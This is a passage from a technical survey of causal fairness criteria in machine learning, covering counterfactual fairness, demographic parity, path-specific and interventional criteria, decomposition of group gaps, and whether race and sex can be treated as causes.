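Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejected the equivalence between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity. Silva was one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017 and is partly defending their own idea, but the mathematical objection is sound. Calling a predictor's output a latent variable does not make it a cause of anyone's test scores, or show what those scores would have been if the person had belonged to another group.

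An example adapted from *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows the problem. A bank approves everyone who passes a credit check, and half of the women and half of the men pass. The table gives three possible mixes of the four possible kinds of applicant. Each mix is the same among women and men.

| Out of 100 applicants | Mix 1 | Mix 2 | Mix 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pass as a woman or as a man | 50 | 25 | 0 |
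| Would fail either way | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Would pass only as a woman | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Would pass only as a man | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Decision depends on sex | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The bank's records look identical in all three cases. It approves 50% of each group, so demographic parity always holds. But its rule is counterfactually fair only in the first case, and in the third, everyone would have received the opposite decision had they been the other sex. Fawkes and Evans prove that parity alone does not limit the share of people whose decision depends on their group.

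Silva's counterexample uses continuous scores. Suppose LSAT scores follow a bell curve in each group, and a school ranks applicants by how many standard deviations they are above their group's average. These standardized scores have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Suppose also that ρ is the correlation between people's scores in one group and the scores they would have had in the other. If an applicant's standardized score is z, the standardized score she would have had in the other group follows a bell curve with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². The rule is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1. In the two LSAT models that no data could distinguish, ρ was 1 and −1. No dataset contains both scores for the same person, so ρ cannot be estimated.

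Parity implies counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions. If race shifts every score by a fixed amount and does not affect the error term, a linear predictor that satisfies parity must be based on that error term, so it is counterfactually fair. But Silva points out that this conclusion depends entirely on the causal assumption, and that no experiment could distinguish this model from one with a separate error term for each group.

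Counterfactual fairness does not always imply parity. A predictor that uses a mother's race, which is a cause of her child's race, can be counterfactually fair with respect to the child's race, but its predictions will usually differ between groups. Silva now says that counterfactual fairness never required adding such causes to the protected attributes, and takes responsibility for the confusing passage in the original paper.

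Parity can still reveal a faulty causal model. In an appendix, Kusner and colleagues observe that if the record and the protected attribute determine the background factors exactly, a predictor based on those factors must satisfy demographic parity, and a violation can be detected in data. Rosenblatt and Witter tested the Level 3 error terms for LSAT scores, which required no labels, and found differences between race and sex groups far too large to be due to chance. They concluded that Level 3 does not meet a necessary condition for the theory. Silva replied that a predictor built on a wrong causal model is no evidence about the definition, and was also unsure what Rosenblatt and Witter's version of Level 3 computed. If it matches the original, the simplest conclusion is that the additive model does not fit the law school data.

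### How the data arose

Other group measures can also correspond to counterfactual fairness. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) studied text classifiers in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They wanted, for example, a program that predicts a film's rating from a review to give the same answer if the reviewer had named a different actor. They found that such a predictor must satisfy different group conditions depending on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

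Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extended this to three common sources of bias. They divide a person's record into the part that the protected attribute affects and the part it does not. A counterfactually fair predictor can use only the unaffected part. They then use the causal graph to determine whether that part is statistically related to the protected attribute in the data.

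Two rules determine whether a path lets association through. A variable blocks the path if two arrows on the path point into it, but comparing only people with the same value of that variable, or including people in the data because of it, opens the path. Any other variable on the path lets association through until the analyst holds it fixed.

With measurement error, the unaffected part of the record influences the true outcome, which influences the recorded outcome, and the protected attribute also influences the recorded outcome. In the arrest example, people in two groups offend at the same rate, but police catch one group more often. Because both arrows point into the recorded outcome, the path between the protected attribute and the unaffected part is blocked, and the two are independent. The group measure that matches counterfactual fairness in this case is demographic parity.

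With selection on the label, a person's true outcome and group both affect whether they appear in the data. Suppose 200 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men have a disease. A blood marker is present in 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people, and sex does not affect it. Doctors send sick men for testing more often than sick women, so sick men are more likely to appear in a hospital's records.

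| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients in the records | 50 | 150 |
| Healthy patients in the records | 400 | 400 |
| Share with the marker | 18% | 29% |
| Share with the marker, among the sick | 80% | 80% |
| Share with the marker, among the healthy | 10% | 10% |
| Share who are sick, among those with the marker | 50% | 75% |

A program that predicts disease whenever the marker is present is counterfactually fair, but it does not satisfy demographic parity in these records. It does satisfy equalized odds, which extends equal opportunity to both outcomes. Among sick people, the rate of positive predictions is the same in each group, and the same is true among healthy people.

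With selection on predictors, whether a person appears in the data depends on their group and the part of their record that their group doesn't affect. For example, men might join a bank whatever their savings, while women join only if they have a lot. The women in the bank's data are then predicted to be more likely to repay, and they do repay more often, but women and men with the same prediction repay at the same rate, a property called calibration.

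Equalized odds and calibration both require ground-truth labels. Only demographic parity can be checked without them, which helps because it is the measure that matches counterfactual fairness under measurement error, when the labels are wrong. The tester still has to know which kind of bias produced the data. In the hospital example, someone who assumed measurement error would reject a fair program because of the 11-point gap. Real data can also contain several of these biases at once, and then all three measures may fail to match counterfactual fairness.

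Anthis and Veitch checked their results on the Adult income dataset, a standard benchmark, after adding an artificial protected attribute and each type of bias. The table shows the gaps they measured between groups, in percentage points, for a predictor designed to be counterfactually fair.

| Bias added | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.05 | 9.1 | −81.6 |
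| Selection on the label | 13.2 | −0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection on predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each row, only the matching measure is almost zero. This confirms that counterfactually fair predictors satisfy that measure, but not that every predictor satisfying it is counterfactually fair.

That second claim depends on an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that cancel exactly. Silva's standardised LSAT score violates it, because subtracting the group average cancels the effect of race on the distribution of predictions. Developers who train a model to satisfy parity may produce the same kind of cancellation. A small gap is therefore weaker evidence of counterfactual fairness if developers trained the model to shrink it. This is a problem for Anthis and Veitch's suggestion that developers use group fairness tools to enforce counterfactual fairness. Veitch and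 colleagues had earlier described the group conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

Anthis and Veitch also assume that nothing in the model causes the protected attribute and that its association with the outcome is "purely spurious". The second assumption means that once we know a person's group, only the part of their record that the attribute doesn't affect helps to predict the outcome. This assumption fails if discrimination in schooling makes some people less likely to repay a loan.

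### Drawing the noise afresh

Generali Lince and colleagues use a counterfactual that keeps a student's ability but redraws the noise in her record. They prove that counterfactual fairness is then equivalent instead to demographic parity among students of equal ability.

The proof assumes that a student's record and group together determine their ability exactly. Two students of equal ability then have the same distribution of counterfactual records, whatever else their actual records contain. The requirement therefore reduces to comparing the predictions for equally able students in each group.

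Drawing fresh noise removes the unknown correlation ρ from Silva's example. The tester then only needs to know how records are distributed among students of a given ability in each group, which could be estimated from data if ability were known. Holding the noise fixed would require knowing how one student's luck would have carried over into the other group. However, with fresh noise the criterion no longer fully compares a student with herself. Her own prediction can change, as long as the distribution of predictions for students like her stays the same.

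The criterion then depends heavily on what counts as ability. If everything in the record is noise, the criterion becomes ordinary demographic parity and Silva's standardised score passes. If it is all ability, there is no noise to redraw and the criterion reduces to the original definition. A tester can compare equally able students without labels, but needs an estimate of their ability, which nobody can check directly.

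Parity at every level of ability implies overall parity, because ability is independent of group in this model, but overall parity does not imply parity at every level. Generali Lince and colleagues simulated two groups in which higher ability raised scores in one and lowered them in the other. Overall parity matches high scorers in one group with high scorers in the other, whereas counterfactual fairness requires matching them with low scorers. A correction that targeted only overall parity removed the overall gap but left 25% of the counterfactual unfairness. On the law school data, using the Level 2 estimate of ability, the same correction left 9%, while their own method left about 1% with almost the same accuracy.

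### The cost for predictions and decisions

If the protected attribute affects the true outcome, a counterfactually fair predictor has to ignore some useful information. Zhou and colleagues give an exact formula for the smallest possible increase in mean squared error:

p(1 − p) × average of (expected outcome in one group − expected outcome in the other)²

Here p is one group's share of the population. Each difference is between people with the same background factors, and the average is over those factors. Suppose a fifth of law students are Black and their first-year averages are 0.5 lower than those of white students with the same background factors. The increase is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5², or 0.04. If the outcome does not depend on race once background factors are fixed, there is no increase.

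In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) studied decisions such as college admissions. They consider decision makers who care about graduation and diversity, and who may disagree about how much diversity matters but agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each racial group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if all of these decision makers prefer another policy that fits within the same number of places.

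They prove that policies satisfying counterfactual fairness, or one of several related causal criteria, are almost always dominated in this sense. "Almost always" here means that exceptions exist but make up a vanishingly small part of all possible populations. The theorem requires the value of admitting different applicants to vary smoothly, without large numbers of applicants tied at the same value. The version for counterfactual fairness also assumes that the information used to compare applicants takes only finitely many values, at least two of which can occur in every group.

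An undominated admissions policy has to admit the most promising applicants in each group, using a threshold that may differ between groups. A policy that meets a causal fairness criterion rarely has this form. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, race affected educational opportunities, which in turn affected preparation and test scores. The best counterfactually fair policy was a lottery that gave everyone the same chance, and it was dominated by another policy that produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

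Counterfactual fairness requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance across all the records that an applicant with the same record might have had in another group. For the record with the highest chance, this is possible only if every record in the average has that same chance. If applicants could have had any test score in the other group, every record in that group must therefore have the highest chance. Comparing everyone else with that group then gives all applicants the same chance, which makes admission a lottery. If the college also knows applicants' ages, which race does not affect, it can admit people by age but still not by test score.

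Fawkes and Evans reach a similar result for predictors that do not take the protected attribute as an input. In almost all models with discrete variables, such a predictor is counterfactually fair only if it relies solely on non-descendants of that attribute. This means that if race affects everything on the record, the predictor must give everyone the same prediction to be counterfactually fair.

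There is an exception when race changes every applicant's score by the same amount. A college could then lower the threshold for the disadvantaged group by that amount and be counterfactually fair without a lottery. The additive law school model makes this assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare, since race probably affects test scores in complicated ways.

One reply is that counterfactual fairness was meant for predictions, not decisions. Silva suggests that a college could predict first-year grades fairly and then allocate places using a separate rule, which might include a minimum intake from some groups. This avoids the theorem about dominated policies, because the final decisions no longer have to be counterfactually fair. It does not avoid the argument for the lottery, which applies equally to a score based on the same records. The theorem also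 depends on judging policies only by whom they admit, so someone who thinks that removing the influence of race is valuable in itself will not be persuaded by it.

Silva acknowledges that a business owner who faces prejudice from local customers may really be more likely to default, so a loan based on a counterfactually fair prediction could leave them in debt. Silva argues that society should share the cost of failure with the borrower, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks.

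### Accuracy in an unbiased population

In the simulated college, race affects who graduates. Anthis and Veitch consider the opposite case, where the protected attribute doesn't affect the outcome and the gap between groups comes from how people were selected into the data. They prove that, in this case, the counterfactually fair predictor that is most accurate on the biased data is also the most accurate of all predictors in a population without that selection.

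Among patients with the marker in the hospital's records, 50% of women and 75% of men are sick, so an ordinary predictor would learn to use sex. A counterfactually fair predictor ignores sex and estimates the risk at 160 out of 240, or 67%, which is the correct rate for both women and men in the full population. The fair predictor is therefore less accurate than the ordinary one on the records but more accurate for the people the hospital serves.

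For selection on the label, the theorem requires the outcome to be equally common in the data and in the target population, as it is here, where 20% of people are sick in both. It does not require this for selection on predictors. The theorem does not cover measurement error, because even a fair predictor would then be trained on wrong labels.

In the experiments on income data with selection on the label, an ordinary predictor was 87.7% accurate on the biased data, compared with 86.1% for the fair predictor. On unbiased data, the fair predictor was more accurate, at 86.6% compared with 85.7%. With measurement error, the fair predictor was 5.9 points less accurate on biased data but 1.7 points more accurate on unbiased data, although the theorem does not guarantee this. With selection on predictors, the two were practically equal on both kinds of data.

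Anthis and Veitch could make this comparison because they had added the biases themselves and still had the original data. A hospital with only its own records would find the fair predictor less accurate. To learn whether the predictor is better for the whole population, the hospital would have to test a random sample of people, including those doctors would not normally refer.

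## Interventional criteria and the causal explanation of a gap between groups

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of the protected attribute on a person's prediction, and no data can confirm what one person's prediction would have been in another group. Some researchers therefore use weaker criteria, which compare population averages under an intervention or rule out only some of the causal paths from the protected attribute to the decision.

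### Equal averages under an intervention

The simplest of these criteria requires the average prediction to be the same whichever group an intervention puts everyone in:

E[Ŷ | do(A = a)] = E[Ŷ | do(A = a′)]

Checking this takes no ground-truth labels and often no experiment. If the records include every common cause C of the protected attribute and a yes-or-no prediction, then

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ_c P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, C = c) × P(C = c)

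This formula gives the 13% firing rate that Makhlouf and colleagues calculated for the case where every teacher has a weak class. The program fires 1% of teachers with weak classes in poor neighbourhoods and 25% in rich ones, and half of the schools are in each. A quantity is identifiable when the causal graph and the observed data allow only one value for it, as they do here.

Kusner and colleagues objected that such averages can hide opposite wrongs, and Plečko and Bareinboim give an invented example of a start-up that hires people at these rates:

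| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Younger applicants | 5% | 25% |
| Older applicants | 25% | 5% |

Half of all applicants are older. The start-up would hire 15% of applicants if an intervention made them all female, and 15% if it made them all male. The criterion therefore holds, even though changing any applicant's gender would raise or lower their chance of being hired by 20 points. The effect appears in averages over narrower groups. The women who apply tend to be younger, so their average chance would be 3.6 points higher if they were men. For the younger women alone, it would be 20 points higher.

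But looking only at a narrow group can also hide discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim describe another hypothetical company, where being a woman lowers an applicant's chance by 9.2 percentage points on average but makes no difference among the most highly educated. The company tells a court that it is mainly concerned with highly educated people, and it does treat women and men in that group alike.

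The same idea applies to policies that change people's lives. In *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) imagine a subsidy for moving to a neighbourhood with good transport. It raises a person's income over ten years by $100,000 if they belong to the minority group and $150,000 if they belong to the majority, because society discriminates against the minority. If there is money for only one subsidy, maximising total income means giving it to someone in the majority. They therefore cap how much anyone's expected outcome under the policy can depend on their group. Any cap below $50,000 would stop the subsidy from going to the majority applicant.

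Their cap compares people using only features that the protected attribute does not affect, so experiments could in principle estimate the quantities involved. Including the affected features would require equations that even a randomised trial cannot test. The method also needs outcome data to predict what each policy would achieve.

### Proxies and resolving variables

Another approach is to judge the variables that lie between the protected attribute and the prediction. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define a resolving variable as one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Choice of department could be one in the Berkeley example. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if the causal graph has a path of arrows

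A → … → Ŷ

with no resolving variable on it. If there are no resolving variables, the protected attribute may not influence the prediction at all. If the true outcome is the only one, the criterion becomes a causal version of equalized odds.

The tester needs the causal graph for this, because no statistic calculated from the groups, features, outcomes and predictions can distinguish an acceptable prediction from an unacceptable one. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two models that produce identical data. In the first, A influences a feature X₁, which influences the true outcome, and the best prediction uses only X₁. In the second, A influences the true outcome, which influences a feature X₂, and the best prediction is A + X₂. The models are constructed so that A + X₂ always equals X₁. If X₁ is a resolving variable, the prediction is acceptable in the first model, where it relies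 on X₁, but not in the second, where it relies on A directly.

The models match only because some causal effects cancel exactly, which violates faithfulness. Someone who assumes faithfulness can sometimes detect unresolved discrimination from data. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that designing a predictor can naturally produce such cancellations.

They also propose a more permissive criterion, which allows any influence of the protected attribute unless it passes through a proxy. A proxy is a variable such as a name or the language spoken at home, which A affects and which should not influence the decision. Writing P for the proxy, a predictor shows no proxy discrimination if

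P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′. An advantage is that changing a name is much easier to imagine than changing someone's race.

Leaving the proxy out of the predictor is enough if it affects none of the other inputs. Otherwise its influence remains. Suppose P is a rating of an applicant's neighbourhood, and each point on it adds 2 points to the applicant's credit score, X. The protected attribute affects both. A lender that predicts repayment with 0.1 × X ignores the rating, but a better neighbourhood still raises the prediction by 0.2 per point. The corrected rule is

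Ŷ = 0.1 × (X − 2P)

The lender must use the proxy to remove its effect. Training on ground-truth labels sets the weight of 0.1, and the fairness condition sets the 2. The rule still lets the protected attribute affect the credit score in other ways.

The lender cannot find the 2 simply by measuring how credit scores vary with neighbourhood ratings, because the protected attribute is a common cause of both. The general procedure requires the structural equations as well as the graph. Kilbertus and colleagues did not test it in experiments.

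A similar correction can remove unresolved discrimination. If education is a resolving variable and the credit score depends on both education and race, the lender can subtract the direct effect of race on the score and keep the influence of education, but only if the predictor takes race as an input. Otherwise, the obvious solution is to drop the credit score, which also discards the acceptable influence of education.

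Other researchers use "proxy discrimination" differently. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on statistical dependence, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that the term covers a cluster of related concerns rather than one clear idea.

### Fairness along selected routes

Sometimes a variable is acceptable on one route and not on another. Path-specific fairness therefore judges whole routes. Let π be the forbidden routes. A predictor is fair if changing the protected attribute along those routes alone has no effect:

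P(Ŷ = 1 with A = a′ along π and A = a elsewhere) = P(Ŷ = 1 with A = a everywhere)

Suppose only the direct route from gender to admission is forbidden at Berkeley. The test changes gender in the admission equation but keeps everyone's department the same. The admission decisions don't change, so they are fair by this standard, although they were not counterfactually fair.

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) traces the idea to Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Chiappa (2019), and extends it to spurious routes. An analyst lists the routes that business necessity justifies, and the effect along every other route must be zero.

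The criterion does not use labels, although training a predictor to satisfy it does. The tester has to know the graph and have enough data to separate the routes. Kilbertus and colleagues considered judging every route too tedious in practice, so they classified variables instead. These quantities also combine two worlds. For example, they may pair the department an applicant would choose as a woman with the admission decision she would get as a man. Nobody can observe that combination directly, so the estimate always depends on assumptions about the causes of both.

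### Repairing the training data

Salimi and colleagues combined interventions with a way to edit the training data, which they describe in *Capuchin* (2019). Their condition fixes other variables as well as the protected attribute:

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(K = k))

Interventional fairness requires that changing the protected attribute by intervention leave the distribution of outcomes the same when any set of other variables K is also fixed at any value k. A start-up fails this test if its hiring rates for women and men differ once an intervention fixes everyone's age. The condition is therefore harder to satisfy through effects that cancel on average.

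Salimi and colleagues found the full condition too restrictive for practical use. They let the user label some variables admissible, meaning the decision may depend on them. Justifiable fairness requires the equation to hold only for sets K that include all the admissible variables. If department is admissible, Berkeley's rule passes.

A sufficient condition for training a justifiably fair classifier concerns the data:

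P(Y = y | admissible and inadmissible variables) = P(Y = y | admissible variables)

Suppose the recorded label Y is whether an applicant was admitted, and department is the only admissible variable. If the arts department admitted 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the data violate the condition, because gender helps predict admission within the department. Adding 40 copies of admitted women's records would raise the women's admission rate to 70 out of 140, which matches the men's 50%. Deleting the records of 40 refused women would also work, since it would leave 30 admitted out of 60. Capuchin inserts and deletes records in this way and is designed to change as few as possible.

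The repair uses labels but does not establish which of them are wrong. The user has to divide the variables into admissible and inadmissible, but the repair does not need the equations that produced the data. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) reports that on the Adult income data, every version of the repair reduced measured discrimination for every classifier tested. The effect was similar to dropping the protected and inadmissible variables, but accuracy was much higher. The paper attributes the extra accuracy to enforcing the condition only approximately, so some of it may come from dependence that a stricter repair would have removed.

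### Splitting a gap into three parts

An analyst can use these criteria to judge whether a predictor is fair, but explaining an observed gap requires knowing how much of it comes from each route. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) derives the causal explanation formula, a general way to divide the gap by route.

Suppose an employer scores job applicants from two religious groups. A is 1 for the majority religion and 0 for the minority one. C is 1 for people who grew up in a city, which influences both their religion and their score. M is years of education:

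M = 12 + 2A + C + ε_M

Ŷ = A + 0.5M + 0.5C

The error term ε_M averages zero. In the majority group, 70% grew up in a city, compared with 20% in the minority group. The average score is 8.7 for the majority and 6.2 for the minority, a gap of 2.5 points. The table starts with the majority applicants and changes one thing at a time.

| Applicants | Average score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Majority applicants as they are | 8.7 | |
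| Majority applicants, scored as if in the minority, with their actual education | 7.7 | 1.0 (direct) |
| Majority applicants, scored as if in the minority, with the education they would then have had | 6.7 | 1.0 (indirect) |
| Minority applicants as they are | 6.2 | 0.5 (spurious) |

The direct effect is the 1 point that the scoring rule adds for the majority religion. The indirect effect is also 1 point, from two extra years of education at half a point each. The spurious effect is 0.5 points. It arises because the share of people who grew up in a city is 50 percentage points higher in the majority, and a city upbringing adds 1 point, half of it directly and half through an extra year of education.

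Intervening to change everyone's religion would move the average score by only 2 points. The other half point of the gap would remain, because where people grew up does not depend on their religion in this model.

The general formula follows the table. Let Ŷ(0, M₁) be the score a person would get if the rule treated them as a minority applicant but their education were what they would have in the majority. Ŷ(0, M₀) also changes their education to what they would have in the minority. Then:

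Direct = E[Ŷ | A = 1] − E[Ŷ(0, M₁) | A = 1]

Indirect = E[Ŷ(0, M₁) | A = 1] − E[Ŷ(0, M₀) | A = 1]

Spurious = E[Ŷ(0, M₀) | A = 1] − E[Ŷ | A = 0]

When we add the three lines, the hypothetical averages cancel and leave the observed gap, E[Ŷ | A = 1] − E[Ŷ | A = 0]. The proof does not depend on the form of the equations, so the split holds even when they are nonlinear. It also applies to recorded outcomes such as salaries, with Y in place of Ŷ.

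The order of the changes makes no difference in the linear example, but it can matter in other cases. If the employer gave majority applicants more credit for each year of education, changing education before the scoring rule would split the gap differently than changing it after. Plečko and Bareinboim recommend averaging the direct and indirect effects over the two orders.

Zhang and Bareinboim use an invented company to show why the explanation of a gap needs a spurious part. The company hires only highly educated people, and education makes people less religious, so it hires fewer believers. In a simulation with 5,000 records, the total, direct and indirect effects of religion were all about zero, and the spurious effect, which came from education, accounted for the whole gap. In another simulation there was almost no gap, because direct and indirect effects of about 80 percentage points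 each cancelled each other out.

Splitting the gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects can also help in choosing a remedy. In a third simulation, the gap was 35.2 points. Removing the direct effect would leave 27.7 points and removing the indirect effect 30.6, but removing the spurious effect would leave only 12.1. This calculation assumes that removing one effect leaves the others unchanged.

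### Estimating the parts from records

The hypothetical averages seem to require counterfactual data, but ordinary records are enough if they contain all the relevant common causes. Zhang and Bareinboim then replace each part with a sum over education levels m and upbringings c. In the order used in the table, the sums are:

Direct = Σ [E(Ŷ | A=1, m, c) − E(Ŷ | A=0, m, c)] × P(m | A=1, c) × P(c | A=1)

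Indirect = Σ E(Ŷ | A=0, m, c) × [P(m | A=1, c) − P(m | A=0, c)] × P(c | A=1)

Spurious = Σ E(Ŷ | A=0, m, c) × P(m | A=0, c) × [P(c | A=1) − P(c | A=0)]

Every term on the right is an average or a frequency that an analyst can calculate from data. If the equations are linear, two regressions are enough, one predicting scores from religion, education and upbringing, and one predicting education from religion and upbringing.

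Plečko and Bareinboim sort the variables into four sets: the protected attribute, the common causes of the attribute and the outcome, the variables the attribute affects, and the outcome. The analyst does not have to draw a complete causal graph, because the arrows within each set do not matter. But the analyst has to put every variable in the right set and assume that no unrecorded cause links one set to another.

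If nobody had recorded where the applicants grew up, the analyst would attribute the full 2.5 points to the causal effects of religion, when the true figure is 2.

An unrecorded cause of both education and scores can do more damage. Suppose motivated people study longer and also do better in the employer's interview. Let V be motivation, which averages zero and is unrelated to religion and upbringing:

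M = 12 + 2A + C + V + ε_M

Ŷ = A + 0.5M + 0.5C + V

The average scores are still 8.7 and 6.2, and the true direct, indirect and spurious effects are still 1, 1 and 0.5. But if V and ε_M vary equally, a regression that leaves out motivation estimates these effects as 0, 2 and 0.5. Among people with the same upbringing and education, minority applicants are on average 1 point more motivated, because they reached that level of education despite a two-year disadvantage. Their extra motivation offsets the 1 point that the employer takes off for their religion. An analyst would therefore clear the employer of direct discrimination, and more data would not correct the mistake.

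This error is less of a threat when a program produces the scores and the tester has all of its inputs. Motivation could then affect the score only through those inputs. The tester could still misjudge why the groups' inputs differ, and so confuse indirect effects with spurious ones.

When unrecorded causes are likely, an analyst can report a range instead of a single number. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does this for the direct, indirect and spurious effects of race on a score that predicts reoffending. Zhang and Bareinboim show that certain experiments could also recover these effects, but they would have to randomise the protected attribute, which nobody can do with race.

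### Gaps in real data

Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* presents software for calculating these splits and applies it to three standard datasets. Plečko and Bareinboim used 2018 census data to analyse the salaries of US government employees. The table compares men with women for salaries and income, Black with white defendants for reoffending, and white with Black students for grades.

| Data | What the analysis split | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
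|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 census | Recorded salaries | $14,000 | $9,980 | $5,126 | −$1,675 |
| Adult income | Predictions of income above $50,000 | 20.3 points | 16.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| COMPAS | Predictions of high reoffending risk | 32.6 points | 15.4 | 7.1 | 10.1 |
| Law school | Predicted average grade | 0.978 | 0.554 | 0.429 | 0.000 |

In the census analysis, the common causes were age, race and nationality. The indirect routes ran through family status, education and work. The negative spurious effect means that differences in age, race and nationality made the gap smaller than it would otherwise have been. The 95% intervals were about $1,000 either side of the direct effect and $800 either side of the indirect one, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either. The three parts add up to $13,431, close to the rounded gap. (The printed formula subtracts the spurious part, but the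 figures match the gap only if it is added.)

Mahajan splits the gap in predictions from models fitted to the data, which the census analysis does not do. The Adult result therefore shows that a logistic regression gave gender a lot of weight, not that employers caused 16.5 points of the gap. The indirect routes covered only years of education and occupation, so any other difference between women and men, such as working hours, could have contributed to the weight on gender. A direct effect is whatever does not pass through the variables the analyst listed, so listing more variables can make it smaller.

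The COMPAS figures also describe a new model fitted to the court records, not the commercial program. The direct effect accounts for 15.4 of the 32.6 points, slightly less than half, although Mahajan attributes most of the gap to it. Age and gender account for the spurious effect of 10.1 points. The gap between Black men and white women was 62.0 points, of which 51.3 were direct.

The law school result is harder to believe. Mahajan's separate test of counterfactual fairness found that changing a Black student's race to white would change the predicted grade by only 0.001, and Mahajan concludes that a model can be fair to individuals but not to groups. But this analysis included no common causes, so the average change for Black students should equal the gap of 0.978, and the two estimates cannot both be correct for the same model.

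Real data can also contain effects that partly cancel. *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) reports two experiments on mortgage records. In one, the gap in loan decisions was 4 points and the direct effect of race was 5.5 points. In the other, the direct effect was 3 points and the spurious effect was about −1.7, but there was no indirect effect and no gap, so a check of statistical parity would have found nothing wrong. The effects do not add up to the gap in either experiment, so their exact sizes are less reliable than the pattern of partial cancellation.

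### Deciding which routes are acceptable

American and European law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means using the protected attribute in the decision. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral practice harms a protected group, though a business may defend the practice as necessary. Plečko and Bareinboim turn this distinction into a procedure. A statistically significant direct effect is evidence of disparate treatment. An indirect or spurious effect is evidence of disparate impact, unless the analyst has declared that route a business necessity.

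The analyst must decide which causes of a gap count as discrimination before calculating their contribution, and cannot derive that decision from the data. In the census example, the analyst decided that pay differences due to age, race and nationality were not discrimination against women, but that differences due to family status, education and work were. Someone else might accept education as a reason for higher pay but reject family status. The $5,126 figure combines the differences due to both, so that person would need to split it further and make more assumptions about how education and family status affect each other.

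Even when people agree about the size of each part of a gap, they may disagree about what it means. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company that hires accountants by their test results. Older candidates do better, and women do better than men of the same age, but women tend to leave the profession earlier, so the female candidates are younger. The company hires women and men at the same rate, because an indirect effect of 14 points in women's favour cancels a spurious effect of 14 points against them. These effects are the same size whether women leave for other careers by choice or are driven out by bad treatment. In the first case the result may be acceptable, but in the second the company is giving women no credit for performing better than men of the same age.

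Judgements about which parts of a gap are legitimate also affect remedies. Courts in the United States require affirmative action to be "narrowly tailored", which Zhang and Bareinboim define numerically. Suppose a gap of 10 points remains after a college has stopped discriminating directly. A preference for the disadvantaged group is narrowly tailored if it closes some or all of those 10 points without creating a gap in the other direction. This definition allows the college to correct the whole remaining gap. A critic who thinks that 6 of the points reflect legitimate differences in preparation would allow a preference that closes only the other 4, even if they accepted every number in the analysis.

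## Whether race and sex can be treated as causes

Every calculation so far has set A to another value, as though someone could change an applicant's race or sex and keep the model's other equations the same. Some statisticians deny that this makes sense. Some legal scholars and philosophers go further and argue that race and sex consist partly of the facts that a causal graph shows as their effects.

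The Berkeley model is a convenient test case, because its graph has only three arrows:

A → D, D → Ŷ, A → Ŷ

The causal arrows run from sex to department, from department to admission, and directly from sex to admission, where the effect is zero. The model gave a woman who applied to an arts department a 10% chance of admission, and estimated that her chance would have been 38% had she been a man. The dispute is over whether that 38% refers to anything.

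### No causation without manipulation

The statistician Paul Holland put forward this slogan in 1986. *Causal Diagrams* quotes the definition behind it, that causes are "only those things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments". In *Causation and Race* (2003), Holland concluded that race is not a causal variable. Race is still useful in causal studies, because the effect of something researchers can change, such as a training course, may differ between racial groups.

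The argument, as Marcellesi (2013) reconstructs it in *Is race a cause?*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Race is a necessary property of a person, so nobody could have been of another race.
2. Statements about what would have happened to someone had they been of another race therefore cannot be true in any informative sense.
3. The causal effect of race on a person is the difference between their outcomes with one race and with another, so it is undefined.
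4. Every cause has a defined effect of this kind.
5. Race is therefore not a cause.

Timing is a further difficulty. An experimenter gives a treatment at a particular moment and holds fixed what came before. But if a person's race dates from birth, almost everything on her application came later. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, compares this with asking how many people would have used Washington's Metro if Hillary Clinton had taken office in January 2017. Nobody can change who took office without also changing the election that led to it.

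Holland's rule removes both arrows from A in the Berkeley graph, because the university cannot assign applicants a sex. It keeps the third arrow, D → Ŷ, because the university could assign applicants to departments at random. Removing the arrows from A also removes the 38%. Women would still have a lower admission rate, but nobody could call that an effect of their sex.

Holland's rule that causes must be manipulable is hard to defend. Moving tectonic plates cause earthquakes, as *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* points out, though nobody can move them. Marcellesi takes another counterexample from Holland, who held that a child's performance at primary school could not be a treatment in an experiment, though it surely affects which secondary school the child attends. Marcellesi also describes an experiment on race that seems possible in principle, in which researchers randomly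 alter embryos' genes and swap the embryos between mothers. This would be morally objectionable, but Holland's rule allows experiments that nobody could carry out for practical or ethical reasons. The experiment would not work, however, if race depends on who someone's biological parents are. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* also notes that Holland never specified what "manipulable" means.

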